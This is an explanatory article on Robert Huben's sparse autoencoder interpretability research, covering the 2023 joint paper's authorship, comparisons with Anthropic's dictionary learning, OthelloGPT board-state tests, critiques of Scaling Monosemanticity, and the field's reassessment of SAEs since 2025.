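Researchers cite *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as both Cunningham et al. 2023 and Huben et al. 2024 because the order of authors changed. The preprint of September 15, 2023 lists Cunningham, Ewart, Logan Riggs, Huben and Sharkey. The 2024 version for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, lists Huben first and Cunningham second, and gives Riggs's surname as Smith. Both forms are still in use. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) puts Cunningham first, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) puts Huben first.

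Huben's first place in the author list does not establish that they made the largest contribution, though first place usually suggests this. The preprint marks Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs as equal contributors and has no statement of who did what. In its summary, the team refers to "3 main researchers" and directs questions about the results to the same three people. Huben said in October 2023 that they had not been on the training side of the project. Huben's actual contribution to the paper remains undocumented.

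### Anthropic's parallel work

On October 4, 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described very similar work at Anthropic. Huben set the two projects side by side within days, in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Both teams used a single hidden layer with ReLU and a loss that combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Both inspected features by hand, scored them with OpenAI's method, and changed them to see how the model's predictions moved. The main differences were these:

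| | Joint paper | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, 6 and 24 layers | custom model, 1 layer |
| Parameters outside the word tables | 19 million and 300 million | about 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Part studied | mainly the residual stream | MLP activations |
| Features per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | tied | untied |
| Biases | encoder only | encoder and decoder |
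| Activations used to train an SAE | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Features that stopped activating | left alone | reset during training |

The joint paper tested the method on larger models, while Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries on far more data. They found that more data made features look sharper and that resetting dead features improved results. Both changes address weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues had reported in the joint paper.

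The difference in weights arose partly because the papers studied different layers. Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss from tying the weights on the residual stream, but untying them kept more features live in MLP layers. When a reader asked Huben about the choice, he thought the available interpretability measures were too crude to show which was better, and gave an argument for tying based on what happens when researchers remove a feature. Suppose a feature with direction X has activation 5. With tied weights, subtracting 5X from the input brings the activation to zero, and the reconstruction also loses 5X. If the decoder uses a different direction Y, the input loses 5X but the reconstruction loses 5Y, so the two changes no longer match.

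Ewart pointed out an advantage of untied weights. If two features are 60° apart and never active together, a tied encoder wrongly gives the second an activation of 0.5 when the first is active at strength 1. An untied encoder can detect the second feature along a direction perpendicular to the first, which gives zero, while the decoder still uses the second feature's correct direction. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated Anthropic's results, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder directions of trained features. He took this as evidence that the two do different jobs and should stay separate. In Huben's 2024 test on a board-game model, untied weights performed slightly better.

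Huben regarded the two projects as a form of replication. Bricken and colleagues also welcomed the agreement, and credited Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several. The two teams found interpretable features in different models and layers, so the result is unlikely to have come from a quirk of one team's code. Their agreement is weaker support for the theory of superposition, because both teams started from Anthropic's earlier work on that theory and built the same preference for sparsity into their training.

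## Tests of what sparse autoencoders miss, 2024 and after

By the end of 2023 there was good evidence that many of the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds make sense to people. Huben then asked whether SAEs find the features that matter. Every feature an SAE finds could be clear and nameable, and the one for deception could still be missing. Huben later described the difference using two probabilities: how likely a concept is to be present when its feature is active, which researchers usually measure, and how likely an SAE is to find a feature if that feature is important, which Huben wanted to know. Measuring the second requires a list of important features, which Huben named "called-shot" features, written before anyone trains the SAE.

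### Looking for the board in OthelloGPT

Nobody has such a list for ordinary language, but one exists for the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a disc that traps a line of enemy discs flips them to its own color. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on the moves of random games. It received no pictures or descriptions of the board, yet Li's team could read the board's state from its activations. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes (simple classifiers trained with labels) could do this too, if they classified each square as empty, own or enemy instead of empty, black or white.

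On March 5, 2024, Huben published a test of whether an SAE finds the same directions without labels. They trained their own OthelloGPT on 640,000 games. It had 25 million parameters, eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. At layer 6 they trained one probe per square, which gave three directions for each of the 64 squares, or 192 in total. The score for "enemy" on a square, for example, was the probe's enemy output minus the average of its other two outputs. For 180 of the directions, the AUROC was above 0.9, meaning that a random board with the property outscores a random board without it more than 90% of the time. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are filled at the start of the game.

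Huben then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the same layer, using the tied-weight design of the 2023 joint paper. Only nine features scored above 0.9 for any square, and all nine detected whether a square was empty. The best feature for identifying a disc's owner scored 0.86, on a corner square, and the best one away from the corners scored 0.83.

The nine successes were also the easy cases. A square is empty until its move appears in the list, so identifying empty squares requires no knowledge of flipping. Corner discs are easier than most because they can never flip. The SAE had no good single feature for the squares whose discs flip, which are the hard part of following a game.

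Huben repeated the training with ten random seeds, changing only the SAE's starting weights and the order of the games. The successes were again on the corners and the ring of squares around the center, so chance alone does not explain which features the SAE finds. In some runs, corner features did separate own discs from enemy discs with an AUROC above 0.9. Huben guessed that the inner squares stand out because players can use them from the start of the game, but did not test this.

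One feature that failed the test was still easy to interpret. It was strongly active when squares F2 to F6 were all white, and partly active when the neighboring squares E2 to E6 were. The pattern was real, but Huben's list contained only single squares.

### Objections to the list and to the training

Joseph Bloom, who develops software for training SAEs, made this the center of his criticism. "You don't get to pick the ontology," he wrote. He argued that a probe can extract information that the model never uses as a unit, and that nobody understood OthelloGPT's computations well enough to know which units to expect. He also argued that the sparsity penalty makes an SAE less likely to learn features for single squares. If a model represents A, and A always occurs with either B or B′, the SAE may learn features for "A and B" and "A and B′" but none for A alone.

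The arithmetic supports him. Suppose A, B and B′ are directions at right angles, each with strength 1. When an input contains both A and B, separate features for them have a total activation of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between A and B can rebuild the same input with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The same is true of A and B′, so the penalty favors the combined features even when the model itself keeps A separate.

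Other objections concerned the quality of the experiment:

- Huben's OthelloGPT made illegal predictions about 5% of the time, against 0.01% for the original, because Huben had trained it for less time on less data.
- About 122 features were active at once, which Bloom thought might be too many. Huben had accepted this number because a perfect description by squares would already need 64.
- Huben had not checked how well the model played with the SAE's output in place of its own activations.
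- Another commenter thought the SAE was badly undertrained and suggested 10 to 100 times as much data. Huben had used 100,000 games, or about 5 million activations, and passed over them four times.

Huben tested some of the suggestions. Untying the encoder and decoder weights helped slightly, and using earlier layers helped much more, with up to 30 good classifiers at layer 3. Huben revised the headline result from 9 of 180 to 33 of 180. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Huben counted the 180 probe directions at layer 6, and another researcher reported that probes become more accurate with depth. That researcher had also intervened on the board-state directions and found that they influenced the model's moves mostly in the middle layers. The count at layer 6 may therefore be low partly because the model has finished using the board state by then and is computing its move. This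 explanation works less well for layer 3, where the SAE still missed most squares, including all but one in the ring between the inner squares and the edge.

The poor quality of Huben's model probably does not explain the result either. A team in Nanda's stream of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, had trained SAEs of several sizes on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT. They reported "extremely similar results" in the comments on Huben's post, and said that after reading it they no longer saw a need to write up their own.

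Replying as Robert_AIZI, Huben agreed that researchers don't get to choose a model's concepts, and said this made the result interesting. A future AI might have one set of concepts that people understand and another that they don't, and an SAE might find many interpretable features while missing the first set. Huben meant the experiment as a single demonstration that this could happen. Huben also softened the claims Bloom had called overstated, said SAEs had "a ton of promise", and hoped no one would abandon them because of the post.

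### What the board-game benchmark added

Bloom had also predicted that combinations of SAE features would classify the board well even if single features did not. A few months later, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues measured how well both classified the board in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024). They trained more than 500 SAEs on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT, and as many on a chess model. The team included Logan Smith, a co-author of the 2023 paper.

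Their first measure, coverage, finds the single feature that best detects each property of the form "there is a black disc on this square" and averages the F1 scores of these features. A feature's F1 score is high only if it is active on most boards with the property and on few boards without it. The second measure, reconstruction, combines features. It selects those that correctly indicate some property at least 95% of the time they are active, fills in the board from whichever of them are active, and compares the result with the real board.

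| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Huben and Bloom were each partly right. Even the best of hundreds of SAEs had no close match for the typical single square, so Huben's result did not come from one badly trained network. But most of the board could be recovered from the features together. Huben's F2-to-F6 feature shows how both can be true. F3 is white whenever the feature is fully active, but the feature is inactive on most boards where F3 is white, so it scores badly as a detector for F3. Enough features of this kind can together cover the board.

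Karvonen and colleagues also improved coverage with a new training method, which replaces the usual sparsity penalty with one that gets closer to counting active features as training proceeds. Larger dictionaries scored better on the board measures too, but the standard measures, which use no labels, showed no difference. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) went further in Bloom's direction. It compared SAEs with probes on OthelloGPT and favored SAEs for features made of several parts, arguing that probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification.

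### Huben's notes on Anthropic's large dictionaries

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, including Huben's co-author Cunningham, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

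Huben responded on June 3 with *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. They welcomed the result and especially liked a feature for errors in computer code. Their main worry was still that nobody had shown SAEs could find particular features of interest, and they thought Anthropic's report gave "ample evidence" that current SAEs could not.

Huben also worried about the names given to features. When Anthropic's best-known feature, named for the Golden Gate Bridge, is very active, the text is almost always about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues noted that it activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Huben compared the feature's name to calling water "the drowning liquid". Reading their graph by eye, he estimated that strong activations made up less than 10% of the total, and that the median activation was on text irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's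 own scoring.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Anthropic had made a version of Claude that talked constantly about the bridge by fixing the feature at ten times its maximum, and weak activations don't interfere with that. But a developer might want to shut down an AI whenever its "code error" feature is active. A low threshold would shut it down for many things that are not code errors, while a high threshold would miss some real errors.

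One of Huben's co-authors on the 2023 paper replied that strong activations affect the model's predictions more than weak ones, so a fair measure should weight activations by size. Huben answered that it might help to ignore activations below about half of a feature's maximum. This would make the features' names more accurate, but an alarm would also need to catch most real errors. To check for misses, Huben proposed in notes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the corresponding feature fails to activate.

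To test whether SAEs find the same features consistently, Huben took 22 safety-relevant features that Anthropic had listed from its 1-million-feature dictionary and looked for counterparts among those listed from its 34-million-feature dictionary. Seven had counterparts; "Villainous plots to take over the world", for example, matched "Expressions of desire to seize power". The other 15, including phishing attacks and political revolution, had none. Huben concluded that even if one feature in Claude could solve AI alignment, finding it might depend on the random seed.

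A reader objected that Anthropic's lists were probably incomplete, and gave an 80% chance that full access to the larger dictionary would reveal counterparts for at least some of the missing features. Huben agreed that this was plausible but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the features, since neat pairs such as criticism of the left and criticism of the right did not look like random picks. The objection is strong because the count compares two selections, and a feature can be in a dictionary without being on the list. Some of the seven matches are also loose, such as the pairing of "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with descriptions of people deceiving others, and the two dictionaries differ in size as well as seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose ran a cleaner test in 2025, training SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B and changing only the seed. In one case, just 30% of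 the features were shared, which supports Huben's conclusion about seeds better than his own comparison did.

The notes also disputed Anthropic's evidence that most features had no strongly correlated neuron. For a random sample of features, Anthropic had searched all earlier layers for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's. For 82% of the features, the best correlation was 0.3 or less. Huben, who had simulated the search with random numbers, thought 0.3 was "insanely large". The simulation assumed 100,000 tokens and about 240,000 neurons, and the best correlation stayed below 0.02. Theory predicts this, because correlations between unrelated series of that length are typically around 0.003, and the largest of 240,000 should be about 0.015.

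The simulation assumes that features and neurons are independent noise, but in a real model they respond to the same text. Huben asked readers for a simple random process that would give 0.3 without making the feature depend heavily on individual neurons, and a shared topic is enough. Suppose that 10% of all tokens are computer code and a neuron is on for exactly those. A feature is on for 1% of tokens, all of them somewhere in the code. The correlation is then

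√((0.01 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.99)) ≈ 0.30,

even though the neuron gives no clue as to which code tokens activate the feature. Huben was right that 0.3 is far above chance, but it is also compatible with Anthropic's claim that the features are not copies of neurons. Anthropic's researchers had also compared a random set of features with their best-matching neurons by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

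When Anthropic reposted the report in May 2026, Templeton and 25 co-authors still described their set of features as incomplete and said they lacked rigorous ways to check whether the features capture what the model computes.

### A test on visible clusters

In the autumn of 2024 Huben tried SAEs on another problem with known answers: sorting points on a plane into clusters that a person can see. They described each point by its closeness to 100 fixed "anchor" points and trained an SAE on those 100 numbers. Only one feature could be active at a time, and that feature determined the point's cluster. Huben ran the test partly because they feared that the interpretability of SAE features might be an illusion, which known answers could expose.

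On two of the four artificial datasets, one with five round clusters and one with ten random ovals, the sorting was nearly perfect in a typical run. For the simplest set, 50 training points plus the anchors could be enough. A grid of 18 clusters caused confusion until Huben used 1,000 anchors and assigned points by the decoder's weights. On lollipop-shaped clusters, the SAE separated the sticks from the heads in the wrong place.

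Huben had not compared the method with standard clustering algorithms such as DBSCAN, and acknowledged that the anchors might be responsible for all of its success. Huben also gave each SAE the correct number of clusters, and their method for finding that number worked on only one dataset. The bigger limitation is probably that only one feature can be active at a time, which makes the SAE close to an ordinary clustering algorithm. SAEs for language models have to separate dozens or hundreds of features that are active together, and Huben had less success with a version closer to Anthropic's.

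### The standing of sparse autoencoders since 2025

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported a gap like the one in Othello on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the model's activations were almost perfect, even for kinds of prompts absent from training. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. Classifiers that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new kinds, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

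Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fell sharply. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, describes colleagues who now say that SAEs don't work, and calls this an overcorrection. Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that SAEs may be weaker tools for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones.

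Called-shot features are by definition concepts that researchers already have in mind, so on this view, results like Huben's are valid, but SAEs should be used differently. This is reasonable for exploratory work, where one surprising feature can justify the effort, but it does not help someone who needs to know that nothing dangerous is missing. An SAE that misses features on a known list may also miss unknown ones, and researchers have no list to check those against.

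### Huben's latest public work

The clustering study is the latest work traceable to Huben and was still the newest post on their LessWrong profile in November 2026. On "From AI to ZI", the notes on Anthropic's report were still the newest post in November 2025. As of July 2026, ML Anthology's *Huben, Robert* page listed two machine learning papers, the attention-head proof and the joint paper on SAEs. As of May 2026, the *Robert Huben* entry in another publication database also listed a 2019 algebra paper on decomposing Betti tables, but nothing after 2024.
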